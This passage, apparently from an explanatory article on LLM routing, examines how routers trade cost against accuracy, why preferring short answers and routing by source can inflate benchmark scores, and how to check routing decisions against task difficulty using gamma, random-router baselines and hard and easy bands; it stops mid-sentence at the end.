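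They repeated the test with an earlier set of 20 models and on three public datasets: RouterBench (11 models and 34,381 requests), SPROUT (13 models and 44,241 requests) and LLMRouterBench (33 models and 3,185 requests). Each time, they paired the cheapest model with the highest-scoring one. The second-hardest band beat the hardest by more than the margin of error everywhere except on RouterBench, where the pair was Mistral 7B and GPT-4. The paper doesn't explain this exception. One possible reason is that RouterBench contains fewer requests that its strongest model can't handle, which would put the peak closer to the hardest band.

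### Why short answers are a bargain

Difficulty isn't the only thing that affects the comparison. The objective counts every correct answer equally, but a long answer costs more.

Suppose the strong model costs $25 per million tokens and the weak one costs almost nothing. A 200-token answer from the strong model costs $0.005, and a 20,000-token answer costs $0.50. Suppose also that escalation raises the probability of a correct answer by 0.05 for the short request and 0.46 for the long one. With $5 to spend, the operator can escalate 1,000 short requests and expect 50 more correct answers, or escalate 10 long ones and expect between four and five more. The objective favours the short requests even though the strong model is much less useful on each of them.

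The important measure is the gain per unit of extra cost. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) uses the same ratio to analyse cascades, which normally escalate the answers that the weak model is least confident about. Its analysis of confidence thresholds relies on the condition that lower confidence means a greater expected benefit per unit of cost. A very hard request that needs a long answer can easily break that condition.

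Wang and colleagues ran their band experiment again, this time sorting the requests by the average length of the models' answers:

- Escalating the fifth with the shortest answers gave 59.5% accuracy at $1.03 per thousand requests. This was only 1.6 points below escalating the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price.
- Escalating the fifth with the second-longest answers gave higher accuracy than escalating the hardest fifth, at 46% of the cost.

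Based on these figures, escalating the hardest fifth of requests gave about 61% accuracy and cost roughly $69 per thousand requests. Wang and colleagues call the preference for short answers "accuracy hacking" because the router uses the better model when doing so is cheapest.

When two requests in the evaluation set differ in both difficulty and answer length, the harder one has the longer answer about 76% of the time. A router that saves money by sending requests with long answers to the weak model will therefore tend to send hard requests there too, even if it has no estimate of difficulty.

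The combined effect is large enough that knowing which requests are hard can make a router do worse than chance. Wang and colleagues simulated a router that knew the true difficulty of every request and escalated the hardest first. With gpt-oss-20b as the cheap model and Opus 5 as the strong one, it scored 1.9 points below the random router at $10 per thousand requests, 3.8 points below at $20 and 6.4 points below at $40. When they replaced gpt-oss-20b with Gemini 3.7 Flash, a far better cheap model, the difference was never more than 0.2 points. So the penalty for escalating the hardest requests first depends heavily on how many easier ones the cheap model gets wrong.

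The preference for short answers also appeared on the other datasets, again except RouterBench. Most RouterBench requests are multiple-choice questions, so the answers differ little in length and there is less to gain from preferring short ones.

Some routers have this preference built in. *CARROT* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that predicts each model's quality and cost separately for every request. This was sensible because earlier routers either ignored cost or treated it as fixed by the model's price, when the cost of an open-ended answer also depends on its length. The router matched or exceeded GPT-4o on several benchmarks at 30% of its cost. Wang and colleagues argue that with a high λ, the same design will probably send requests with short answers to the strong model.

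This isn't obviously a fault. Long answers cost more, so an operator who wants the most correct answers for a fixed sum should take length into account. But the objective gives a trivia answer the same value as a repaired spreadsheet. If people care more about the tasks that need long answers, the router is saving money on the requests that matter most to them.

### Routing by where a request came from

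Researchers usually test routers on a mixture of benchmarks, each with its own subject, difficulty and typical answer length. A router can score well on such a mixture by recognising which benchmark a request came from and sending all of that benchmark's requests to one model. Dekoninck and colleagues' example above works this way, because its quality estimates depend only on whether a request is about maths, code or something else.

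To measure how much this helps a router, Wang and colleagues used training data to assign each source (the dataset a request came from) to a single model, then compared the result with random routing on new requests. When they charged each answer its actual cost, routing by source beat random routing at the two lowest budgets. When they instead charged each answer its model's average cost, routing by source either tied with random routing or did worse. Much of the apparent routing skill at low budgets therefore came from sending sources with short answers to the expensive models.

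In a comparison that didn't involve cost, Li and colleagues found that the leading routers scored close to an ideal assignment of each dataset to its most accurate model. The same routers did badly on requests that few models could answer. On 410 requests that at most three of 20 small models got right, two of the leading routers chose a correct model 24.6% and 23.2% of the time, compared with at most 15% for random choice. The routers had learned something about individual requests, but most of their overall score probably came from broad differences between datasets.

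Routing by source is safe only if the requests within each source are about equally hard. A router that is given only the source makes the same prediction for every request from it, like the calibrated but useless router in Elbakoury and colleagues' example. If most of a source is easy, its few hard requests go to the weak model with the rest. If a training set contains mostly challenging maths, the router makes the opposite error and sends trivial sums to the strong model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* found much the same with maths and coding requests.

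On SPROUT, routing requests by source worked better than routing them by true difficulty. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that SPROUT's models had different specialities. They found little specialisation among their own 26 models.

### If both models would fail

There is a serious case for leaving the hardest requests on the weak model, because if both models would give a wrong answer, the cheaper wrong answer loses nothing that the benchmark measures. *AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) makes it a design goal not to escalate requests that no model can solve. Jitkrittum and colleagues likewise call it wasteful to escalate when the second model does no better than the first. The ideal router in Hu and colleagues' benchmark picks the cheapest model whenever several do equally well, so a request that every model fails goes to the cheapest one. *LLMRank* removes such requests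 from its data.

The saving benefits other users as well as the operator. In the Rasch example, 100 escalations at d = 5 produce about 4 more correct answers, while 100 escalations at d = 1 produce about 46. On a fixed budget, every attempt at a nearly impossible request uses up a strong-model call that could probably have solved someone else's request.

Wang and colleagues reply that users would still prefer the more capable model to try, and would ask it themselves if they knew that a weaker one had answered. They didn't survey users, and they acknowledge that this claim is a value judgement. They treat the part of their proposed evaluation that depends on it as optional for readers who disagree.

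Their position is easiest to defend when a wrong answer can still be useful. A failed proof may contain the right idea, and a program with one bug is better than one that doesn't run, but pass-or-fail grading gives them all a zero. Wang and colleagues' own data include some office tasks that an LLM judge marks against a detailed rubric, and an answer needs at least half of the marks to pass. An answer with 45% therefore counts the same as an empty one. They say that partial credit could distinguish between two failures but is difficult to assign.

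Some of the failures may also be grading errors. Garg and Sagtani found that on 17.0% of their requests, no model earned full marks, but their judge tended to mark down the larger models on knowledge questions even when those models had chosen the correct letter. A router trained on those grades would learn not to escalate some requests that the large model had answered correctly.

How the user pays also matters. A subscriber loses only some waiting time if the strong model tries and fails, so Wang and colleagues' assumption about preferences seems reasonable there. Someone who pays per token might prefer a wrong answer for half a cent to one for 50 cents, and might like even better to be told that the request is probably beyond both models. AutoMix doesn't tell users this. When it doesn't escalate, it keeps the small model's answer, even if its checks suggest that the answer is wrong.

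### How much of this is under-routing?

Some of the requests that this objective leaves on the weak model are under-routed, because only the strong model would have solved them. In the Rasch example, if 100 requests at d = 5 all go to the weak model, and the two models' successes are independent at a given difficulty, both models would fail about 95 of them. Those 95 aren't under-routed, but the other five or so are.

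The router's predictions for these requests, 4.7% and 0.7%, are correct, but they don't show which five the strong model could solve. If the router could identify those five, each would have a gain of 1 instead of 0.04, and the router would usually escalate them under the same objective. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe this ideal case, in which a router with access to every outcome escalates only the requests that the first model gets wrong and the second gets right. This holds as long as the extra cost is high enough to rule out ties but too low to outweigh a correct answer.

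Even a perfectly accurate router will send a hard request to the weak model if the strong model's extra cost exceeds the value the objective assigns to a correct answer. Suppose λ is 5 per dollar, which values a correct answer at $0.20, and the strong model's long answer would cost $0.50 more than the weak model's. Even if the router predicts with certainty that only the strong model will succeed, it will choose the weak one, because the gain of 1 is less than the penalty of 2.5. The operator can prevent this under-routing only by lowering λ or changing how the objective charges for length.

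## Why can routing figures look good while quality falls?

A router can meet its cost target and keep most of its average accuracy while failing many more hard requests. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are hard. The weak model gets 95% of the easy requests and 20% of the hard ones right, while the strong model gets 97% and 70% right. The operator pays for 2,000 calls to the strong model.

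Router A sends all 1,000 hard requests to the strong model, along with 1,000 easy ones. Router B classifies only half of the hard requests as hard, so it sends the strong model 500 hard requests and 1,500 easy ones. 9,270 requests get correct answers under Router A and 9,030 under Router B.

| | Weak model only | Router B | Router A | Strong model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the strong model | 0% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
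| Correct, all requests | 87.5% | 90.3% | 92.7% | 94.3% |
| Correct, hard requests | 20% | 45% | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy as a share of the strong model's | 92.8% | 95.8% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Performance gap recovered | 0% | 41% | 76% | 100% |
| Agreement with oracle labels | 92.8% | 79.6% | 86.1% | 7.2% |

(The last row assumes that the strong model solves everything the weak one does, and leaves out requests that neither can solve.)

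The routers differ by 25 percentage points on hard requests but by only 2.4 overall, because hard requests are a tenth of the traffic.

### Money saved and share of traffic

The two routers both send 80% of traffic to the weak model, so at a flat price per call they cost the same. If a strong call costs 25 times as much as a weak one, each router saves 77% compared with using the strong model for everything. Neither figure depends on which requests go to which model.

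With more realistic prices, the router that fails more people can look better because its bill is lower. Suppose hard requests need answers three times as long from either model. Router A then saves 64%, while Router B, the worse router, saves 72% because it avoids half of the most expensive calls.

The size of a saving also depends on which model the router is compared with. *HyDRA* (Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes the router that Microsoft built for GitHub Copilot. On a test set of Copilot requests, one setting saved 37.5% compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive model the router could choose. But GPT-5.3-Codex was cheaper than Sonnet and did better on this test. Compared with GPT-5.3-Codex, the router saved about 31% and gave slightly worse answers.

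A lower cost per request may not reduce the total cost. When Copilot replaced its previous routing system with this one, the cost per model request fell by 2.3%, but the total cost stayed roughly flat because the number of requests rose. Calculating savings from token prices alone can also overstate them. On a set of programming problems, Garg and Sagtani found that their smallest model wrote 1.65 times as many tokens as the largest.

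### Agreement with oracle labels

Agreement with oracle labels seems to measure routing directly. *RouterArena* (2025), a public platform for comparing routers, reports a similar figure, the share of requests that a router sends to the cheapest model that can answer them correctly.

In the example, sending every request to the weak model matches 92.8% of the labels, more than either router does. Most requests carry the weak model's label, so the many easy requests that Router A escalates usually count as errors. The routers trained on lopsided labels reached 79% in the same way, while finding almost none of the requests that needed a larger model.

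Counting each type of error separately makes the measure useful. Only the strong model can solve 680 of the 10,000 requests. Router A under-routes 160 of these, Router B under-routes 400, and a service that uses only the weak model under-routes all 680. Moslem and Kelleher note that most published methods combine wrong answers and wasted money in one score, so an expensive correct answer and a cheap wrong one can score the same.

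Some routing figures count only one kind of error. Garg and colleagues report a "misroute rate", the share of requests that a cheaper model would also have solved. This measures only over-routing, so a service that always uses the cheapest model scores 0%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the cheapest model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0% but resolved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 74.2% for Sonnet. When the team set its router to spend less, the misroute rate improved from 70.2% to 19.8%, but the share of issues resolved fell from 74.0% to 71.0%.

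### Average accuracy and the gap recovered

Developers often report a router's accuracy as a percentage of the strong model's. This can make the loss in accuracy look small, because even the weak model alone scores 92.8% by this measure. Router B scores 95.8%, only three percentage points higher.

Ong and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring from the weak model's score instead of from zero. Their performance gap recovered is

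(router − weak) / (strong − weak),

where each term is an average score. Router B recovers (90.3 − 87.5)/(94.3 − 87.5), or 41% of the gap, and Router A recovers 76%. A random router recovers the same share of the gap as the share of traffic it escalates, here 20%. The thriftier Copilot setting shows how much the choice of measure matters. It kept 95.7% of Sonnet's success rate on the software issues but recovered only a third of the gap between GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet.

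A router that always picks the strong model recovers the whole gap but saves no money, so Ong and colleagues combine the measure with cost in two ways. The first averages the gap recovered over ten escalation rates. The second, the call-performance threshold, is the smallest share of strong-model calls that recovers a chosen part of the gap. A router that recognised every hard request in the example could recover half of the gap by escalating 6.8% of traffic. That would be an excellent score, but 320 hard requests would still go to the weak model, and success on hard requests would be 54% instead of 70%.

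The gap recovered is also an unstable measure when the two models' scores are close. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash trailed Opus 5 by 1.6 points over 800 requests, or about 13 answers. One more or one fewer correct answer therefore changes the gap recovered by almost 8 points, and they ran each model only once per request.

In *SATER*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem they call performance gap bias. If the models score similarly and the difficult questions are easy to recognise, escalating a few questions can recover most of the gap, even if the router sorts the rest badly. In the example, the hard tenth of the traffic accounts for 500 of the strong model's 680 additional correct answers.

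A router can also do badly at low escalation rates and still earn a good average across many budgets, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*. That average reflects the strong model's ability as well as the router's skill. To separate the two, the researchers measure how often a router ranks a request that the small model fails above one that it solves, where guessing gives 50%. Across three familiar datasets, one method scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, and the best scored 68.7%, yet their average performance at low escalation rates differed by less than three points (75.3 and 78.0).

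Small tests make such differences easy to miss. On the 500 software issues, Garg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any setting of their router and always using Sonnet. This was true even of the setting that resolved 16 fewer issues (3.2 percentage points), because a gap that small could be due to chance in a sample of 500. The result doesn't rule out a real loss of the same size.

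### The answer that the service never sees

All these quality measures require a comparison with what the other model would have done. Benchmark developers can make this comparison because they run every model on every question, but a live service has only the chosen model's answer. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats this missing answer as a standard problem of causal inference.

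Comparing the two models' success rates in the log can also be misleading. With Router A, the weak model succeeds on 95% of the requests it receives and the strong model on 83.5%. The better model looks worse because it receives all the hard requests. With Router B, both succeed on 90.3%, so an operator could easily conclude that the models are equally good and that escalating more requests would waste money.

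Counting a router's mistakes requires both models' results on the same requests, because even their true success rates don't show which requests each model solves. Suppose Router B sends 500 hard requests to the weak model, which fails 400 of them, and the strong model would have solved 350 of the 500. The number of under-routed requests is 250 if the strong model solves all 100 that the weak model does, but 350 if it solves none of them.

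Statistical corrections can fill some of the gap. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, estimate how model t would have done on request x as

r(x, t) + [t was used] × (y − r(x, t)) / p(t | x).

Here r is the predicted result, y is the logged result, p is the estimated chance that the service would pick model t for this request, and the square bracket is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. Suppose one of ten similar requests went to the strong model and succeeded. If the predicted success rate was 0.5, the other nine each count as 0.5 and this one counts as 0.5 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.5. The average is 1.0, which matches the one observed result from the strong model. With many such requests, the method can correct for both poor predictions and the way past routing selected the cases.

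A router with a fixed threshold never sends low-scoring requests to the strong model, and those are exactly the requests the operator needs to check. To learn about them, the service has to sometimes break its rule and send some to the strong model instead, or run both models on a sample of them.

#### When one answer changes the next step

Even complete logs from both models aren't enough to evaluate a router for agents that work in many steps. If the router switches models halfway through a programming task, the new model takes different actions and gets different results, so neither model's log records what happens next.

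In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted software agents partway through their tasks with a different model. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the logged one in 74–77% of cases. When the same model continued, its first action differed in 6–35% of cases, depending on how it was run.

Gonuguntla then used the logs to predict whether each switched run would succeed. The predictions were right 97–100% of the time, but only because these small models nearly always failed. In five runs, either the prediction or the actual result was a success, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Five cases are too few to measure the size of the problem, but they show how predictions can match results almost every time without correctly predicting any successes.

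### Grading that shrinks the difference

Quality figures also depend on the grader. Garg and Sagtani graded the same MMLU and MedQA answers in two ways. The LLM judge decided whether an answer was correct and complete, while exact match compared the chosen letter with the answer key:

| | Smallest model | Largest model | Largest model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLM judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
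| MMLU, exact match | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA, LLM judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA, exact match | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

On MMLU, the judge understated the largest model's advantage by almost half. An operator who relied on it would underestimate the harm of sending these questions to the smallest model. If a judge understated the strong model's advantage on the hard requests in the 10,000-request example by the same proportion, the difference in overall accuracy between Routers A and B would appear to be about 1.3 points instead of 2.4.

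On MedQA, the judge overrated the two largest models by 5.5 to 5.9 points and underrated the two smaller ones by 4.8 to 8.2 points. Garg and Sagtani attribute this to confident, well-organised medical prose, which earned full marks even when the multiple-choice answer was wrong. This error exaggerates the benefit of escalation and hides the strong model's mistakes on escalated requests.

The judge is only partly responsible for the difference on MMLU. Garg and Sagtani limited answers to 256 tokens on MMLU and 512 on MedQA, which cut off 65% and 57% of them, respectively. If a model gave the right letter early but was cut off while explaining it, exact match could count the answer as correct while the judge marked it down as incomplete. If the model was cut off before choosing a letter, neither method could give it credit. Training or testing a router on these grades therefore partly rewards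 it for choosing models that finish within the limit.

Exact match works only if the grading program can find a letter in the answer. On MMLU, it failed to find one in 12.4% of the smallest model's answers and 5.4% of the largest model's, mostly because the answers had been cut off. Garg and Sagtani left these answers out of the exact-match scores. Counting them as wrong would widen the largest model's advantage over the smallest from 28.9 points to about 31.

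These measured differences are more useful than the paper's headline figure, an "opportunity cost" of 13–17 points. The paper describes that figure in one place as accuracy lost by poorly trained routers and in another as distortion caused by grading and truncation. It also doesn't show how it calculated the upper end.

The Copilot router was trained on the difference between a judge's scores for a strong model's answers and a weak model's answers. If the judge misses a mistake in the weak model's answer, the training label may mark the request as not needing the strong model. The judge's agreement with human labels was 0.24, compared with 0.64 among the human graders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

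### What users reveal

Users can notice errors that automatic graders miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise answers that users had objected to in real conversations, once with the objection included and once without it. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26% of cases, respectively.

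They then looked at cases in which only the revision that used the objection had fixed the problem. An LLM judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These percentages are uncertain because a second LLM decided whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on real conversations. The second LLM agreed well with human checkers in another test, which used errors planted in good answers. In that test, the judge preferred the corrected answer 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

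The larger model also judged the smaller one's revisions. It picked the right revision 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with help. A judge may therefore be least reliable on the requests hardest for models, which are also the most at risk from under-routing.

User complaints are hard to use as a count of failures. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the content of users' feedback helped improve a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute such results to biased judges, but also found that only about half of the objections in their own data pointed to a fault that would matter to everyone. Many of the rest reflected personal preferences, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it to be vegan.

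Users also can't report errors they don't notice. Suppose they report 10% of failures on easy requests but only 2% on hard ones, where mistakes are more difficult to spot. Per 10,000 requests, Router B then fails on 250 more hard requests than Router A but draws only about four more complaints (about 53 versus 49).

Satisfaction scores can also look good while many conversations fail. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 college students reported on their ordinary use of ChatGPT for two weeks. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, although 23.1% of the conversations didn't achieve what the student wanted. The students chose which conversations to submit, so 23.1% isn't a general failure rate. It also leaves out failures the students didn't notice, because the researchers counted a failure only if the student's comment or rating indicated one.

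Conversations with several turns failed 2.5 times as often as those with one. Longer conversations can therefore be a sign of trouble, though harder tasks probably take more turns even when they go well.

Garg and colleagues compared Copilot's new router with the previous routing system for 14 days, with close to a million users on each side. Users of the new router sent 1.7% more messages, which the team counts as better engagement, though some of those messages could have been second attempts after a bad answer. The share of users who came back over the next few days didn't change measurably, which is evidence against a large, obvious decline in quality. But both groups used a router, so the test can't show how much quality users lost compared with always having the strong model.

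Retries are most informative when the user switches models. If someone repeats a failed request on a stronger model and it succeeds, the service gets a rough version of the missing comparison between models, though the user may have explained the task better the second time. A retry in the same Copilot conversation usually provides no comparison, because the router normally keeps the model it chose at the start.

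Abandonment is the most ambiguous signal, because a user who leaves after one answer may have got what they needed, given up, or accepted a wrong answer.

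## How can routing decisions be checked against task difficulty?

To check a router's decisions against task difficulty, an operator needs a set of requests with gradable answers and a record of which model the router picked for each. Wang and colleagues did this with 800 benchmark requests, and most of the steps below follow their method.

### Step 1: Measure difficulty without the router

Evaluators can measure difficulty by running a fixed set of models on every request, grading the answers, and recording the share of models that failed. The expense is manageable. For LLMRouterBench, Li and colleagues paid about $2,770, including the LLM judges, for some 161,500 answers from 13 leading models, or 1.7 cents per answer.

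A request's difficulty rating depends on which models are in the set. *RouterArena* uses 42 models and calls a request hard if at most four of them get it right, medium if 5 to 19 do, and easy if 20 or more do. Its models range from GPT-5, which answered 74% of the requests correctly, to an early Llama 2 model, which answered 18% correctly. Suppose the best 15 models solve a request and the other 27 don't. *RouterArena* would call it medium. Wang and colleagues would call it hard, because the share of models that fail is 27/42, or 0.64, and they draw the line at 0.5. But the request is easy for a router that chooses between two of those 15 models, since both can solve it.

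The set of models used to measure difficulty should therefore resemble the models the router can choose, and it needs updating as new ones appear. Wang and colleagues picked 20 models in June 2026 and added six in August. Six of the 26 entries are versions of DeepSeek's models, so a question that all six get wrong gains 0.23 in difficulty from one company's weakness. The operator can check for this by recalculating the difficulties with one entry per company and seeing whether the order of the requests changes much. It also helps to leave out the router's own two models, since otherwise their failures count towards the difficulty that the operator uses to judge them.

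#### How much a single run can mislead

Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per request. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) ran 14 current models twice on 294 questions, with identical settings chosen to remove randomness. Even so, 221 of the 4,116 results (5.4%) switched between right and wrong. Coding accounted for 73 of the switches and maths for one. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no switches and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32.

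With ordinary random sampling, inconsistency can be much greater. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) drew 30 answers per model to each of 500 competition maths problems. Llama-3.3-70B was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on 195 of them. Two newer reasoning models from Nvidia were inconsistent on 65 and 63.

Averaging over many models removes most of this noise. If a model solves a request with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single result. Lee's 5.4% disagreement rate therefore implies an average variance of about 0.027. If the models' chance errors are independent, a difficulty estimate from one run of each of 26 models has a typical error of √(0.027/26), or about 0.03, which is less than the effect of one model changing its result. That is accurate enough to separate clearly easy requests from clearly hard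 ones. Requests near the dividing line could still change sides on a rerun, so extra runs are most useful for them.

### Step 2: See whether harder requests go to stronger models

The Goodman–Kruskal gamma measures whether the router's choices rise with difficulty. Take every pair of requests that differ in difficulty and went to different models. The pair is concordant if the harder request went to the stronger model, and discordant if it went to the weaker one. Then

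gamma = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant).

With four requests, ordered from easiest to hardest, and two sent to each model, four pairs count:

| Models chosen, easiest request first | Concordant | Discordant | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak, weak, strong, strong | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| weak, strong, strong, weak | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| strong, strong, weak, weak | 0 | 4 | −1 |

In the middle row, the easiest request forms a concordant pair with each of the two escalated requests, and the hardest forms a discordant pair with each.

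A gamma of 0.2 means that 60% of the pairs are in the right order and 40% are in the wrong one. When a router has more than two models, Wang and colleagues rank the models by their scores on a public index of ability. They prefer gamma to Spearman correlation because of how Spearman treats ties. With two models and 10% of requests escalated, a perfect router has a gamma of 1, but its Spearman correlation can't exceed about 0.52.

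Gamma measures only whether the router escalates harder requests ahead of easier ones. A router that escalates only the hardest request in a thousand scores 1, even if many others needed the strong model, so gamma has to be read together with the escalation rate.

#### Why the order within each source matters

A router can achieve a high gamma solely by recognising where requests came from. Suppose there are ten trivia questions and ten maths problems, and every maths problem is harder than every trivia question. The router sends all the trivia to the weak model except the easiest question, and all the maths to the strong model except the hardest problem. Of the 100 pairs split between the two models, 81 are concordant and 19 are discordant, so gamma is 0.62. Within trivia or maths alone, gamma is −1, because whenever the router splits two requests of the same kind, it sends the harder one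 to the weak model.

Wang and colleagues therefore calculate gamma separately within each source and average the results. A company could do the same with its own traffic, grouped by product feature, customer or type of task. Wang and colleagues also report how far the source alone determines the chosen model, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 means completely. A high value is suspicious when the within-source gamma is near zero, but not on its own, because some sources really are harder than others.

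The within-source average needs more data than the overall gamma. For the commercial routers, with 800 requests, the margin of error was between 0.06 and 0.14 for the overall gamma and up to 0.21 for the within-source average.

### Step 3: Compare with a random router at the same cost

Even a router with a good gamma may not be worth its cost. The standard test is whether it gives more correct answers than a random router with the same average cost. Nobody has to build the random router, because its expected results follow from the averages of its two models. If the weak and strong models cost c(weak) and c(strong) per request, and the router under test costs c, the random router escalates a share

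p = (c − c(weak)) / (c(strong) − c(weak)),

and its expected accuracy is p times the strong model's plus (1 − p) times the weak model's.

Suppose the weak model costs $2 per thousand requests and gets 70% right, and the strong one costs $102 and gets 90% right. A router that costs $42 and gets 76% right is worse than routing at random. Sending a random 40% of requests to the strong model would also cost $42 but would get 78% right.

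The models available to the random router determine what the test can show. Wang and colleagues first used a strong pair, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. A router can lose to that pair because it chooses badly or because it has poor models to choose from. They then limited the random router to models that the tested router could also use, so a loss could not be explained by a lack of access to newer or cheaper models.

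This baseline predates most of the routers it is now used to evaluate. Hu and colleagues included it in RouterBench in 2024 as the "zero router", and none of the learned routers they tested beat it.

A router can pass the test by escalating requests with short answers, and a router that escalates the hardest requests first can fail it, for the reasons given earlier. The test also becomes uninformative when the weak model is very good. With Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, the random router's accuracy was 81.2% at $10 per thousand requests and 81.5% at $40. Given margins of error of one to three points, hardly any router could be distinguished from the random one.

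### Step 4: Score hard and easy requests separately

Wang and colleagues propose a different way to score routers. They put every request with a difficulty of at least 0.5 into a hard band, which held 26.2% of their set, and the rest into an easy band. They then judge a router by three figures:

- the share of the hard band that it escalates
- its accuracy on the easy band
- its cost on the easy band

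They also price every answer at its model's average cost rather than its actual cost, so a router gets no credit for saving the strong model for requests with short answers.

The first figure rests on the judgement that users would want the better model to try a request even if both models would fail, so it rewards a router for escalating such requests. The change to average costs doesn't depend on that judgement. Wang and colleagues also call the choice of dividing line subjective, since it depends on the roster and the price the operator has in mind.

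The two routers from the previous section's example of 10,000 requests show what this method adds. Both escalated 20% of traffic, and their overall accuracy differed by only 2.4 points. The table below treats the example's 1,000 hard requests as the hard band and measures cost in calls to the weak model, with a strong call costing 25. The last column covers the 680 requests that only the strong model can solve:

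| | Hard band escalated | Easy-band accuracy | Easy-band cost | Escalated, of those only the strong model solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model only | 0% | 95.0% | 1.0 | 0% |
| Random router | 20% | 95.4% | 5.8 | 20% |
| Router B | 50% | 95.3% | 5.0 | 41% |
| Router A | 100% | 95.2% | 3.7 | 76% |
| Strong model only | 100% | 97.0% | 25.0 | 100% |

Router A is 0.1 points less accurate than Router B on the easy band because it escalates fewer easy requests.

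The last column counts only the requests on which escalation changes the outcome. It isn't part of Wang and colleagues' method, but an operator who rejects their value judgement could use it instead of the first column. The two can differ greatly. On their hard band, Opus 5 led Gemini 3.7 Flash by 7.2 points, with a margin of error of 7.6, so most escalations there would have made no difference that the grading could detect.

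The method's score also omits the cost of requests in the hard band. Those requests tend to have the longest answers, so a router could score perfectly and still exceed its budget. An operator would need to track actual spending separately.

The scoring method can change whether routing by difficulty appears better or worse than random routing. With gpt-oss-20b as the weak model, routing by true difficulty did worse than random under the usual scoring. Under the revised scoring, it did significantly better than random on the easy band at most budgets.

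### What the public benchmarks check

Public benchmarks cover parts of this procedure:

| Benchmark | Size | Use of difficulty | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench (Hu and colleagues) | 405,000 answers, 11 models | None | Random mix of efficient models |
| *RouterArena* | 8,400 requests, 42 models for difficulty | Accuracy and cost in three bands | Other routers, and the cheapest correct model |
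| LLMRouterBench (Li and colleagues) | 23,945 requests, 33 models | Accuracy by number of models that succeed | Random choice, best single model, perfect choice |
| Wang and colleagues | 800 requests, 26 models | Gamma, hard and easy bands | Random router at the same cost |

RouterBench's models date from 2023, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

*RouterArena* comes closest to a public check of routing against difficulty, but it reports accuracy and cost for each difficulty band, not how often requests were escalated to a stronger model. The *CARROT* router, for example, cost $1.79 per thousand easy requests and $2.36 per thousand hard ones, while its accuracy fell from 95% to 9%. The higher cost could mean that it escalated more of the hard requests or just that the answers were longer.

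Its measure of optimal selection can also mislead, because it compares each router only with the models in that router's own roster. RouterDC, for example, ranked second for choosing the cheapest correct model, yet it answered only 32% of requests correctly, the lowest score of the twelve systems. All seven of its models were small, so it could not overspend on an expensive model or escalate to a strong one.

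*RouterArena* adds a useful check that the others lack. It rewrites 420 requests with paraphrases, synonyms, grammatical changes or typing errors, and counts how often the router still picks the same model. A low score suggests that the router is responding to wording that has little to do with the task's difficulty, but a high score doesn't prove much, since a router that always chooses the weak model would get 100%.

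### Step 5: Estimate how much a better router could gain

On LLMRouterBench's set of 20 small models, the best single model averaged 68.0% and the best router 71.9%. An oracle, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, averaged 91.6%. Some of the roughly 20-point gap between the best router and the oracle is luck rather than under-routing, so a better router would not close all of it.

*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) explains why an oracle can score higher than any real router. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of solving a request. A router that must choose one of them can't do better than 50%. The oracle counts the request as solved if either recorded answer is right, which happens 75% of the time if the answers are independent. In general, if model m solves a request with probability p(m), the best possible router achieves the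 largest p(m), while the oracle, again assuming independence, achieves 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p(m)).

For 11 small open models, this difference was 0.4 points on grade-school maths, 3.5 on competition maths and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions. For a roster of three models, two of them strong reasoning models, it was only 0.6 points on the same competition maths. There, always using the better model gave 96.1% and a perfect one-model choice gave 97.4%, so even perfect routing would have added only 1.3 points. An oracle based on one recorded answer per model would have scored between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which answer Chen happened to keep.

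The share of an oracle gap that comes from luck varies with the set of models. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) found that chance alone could reproduce much of the gap for models that had received only light additional training, and suggests testing for this before investing in a router. But luck explained little of the gap in the tests by Lu and colleagues described earlier.

#### What a router can see before the answer

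A router may be unable to close even the part of the gap that isn't luck. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, distinguish the oracle's advantage over the best single model from two other quantities. The first is the most that any router could gain from the information it has before the answer, such as the text of the request, and it can't exceed the oracle's advantage. The second is what a trained router actually gains on new requests, and it can't exceed the first.

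They measured the two ends of this scale with eight small models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters:

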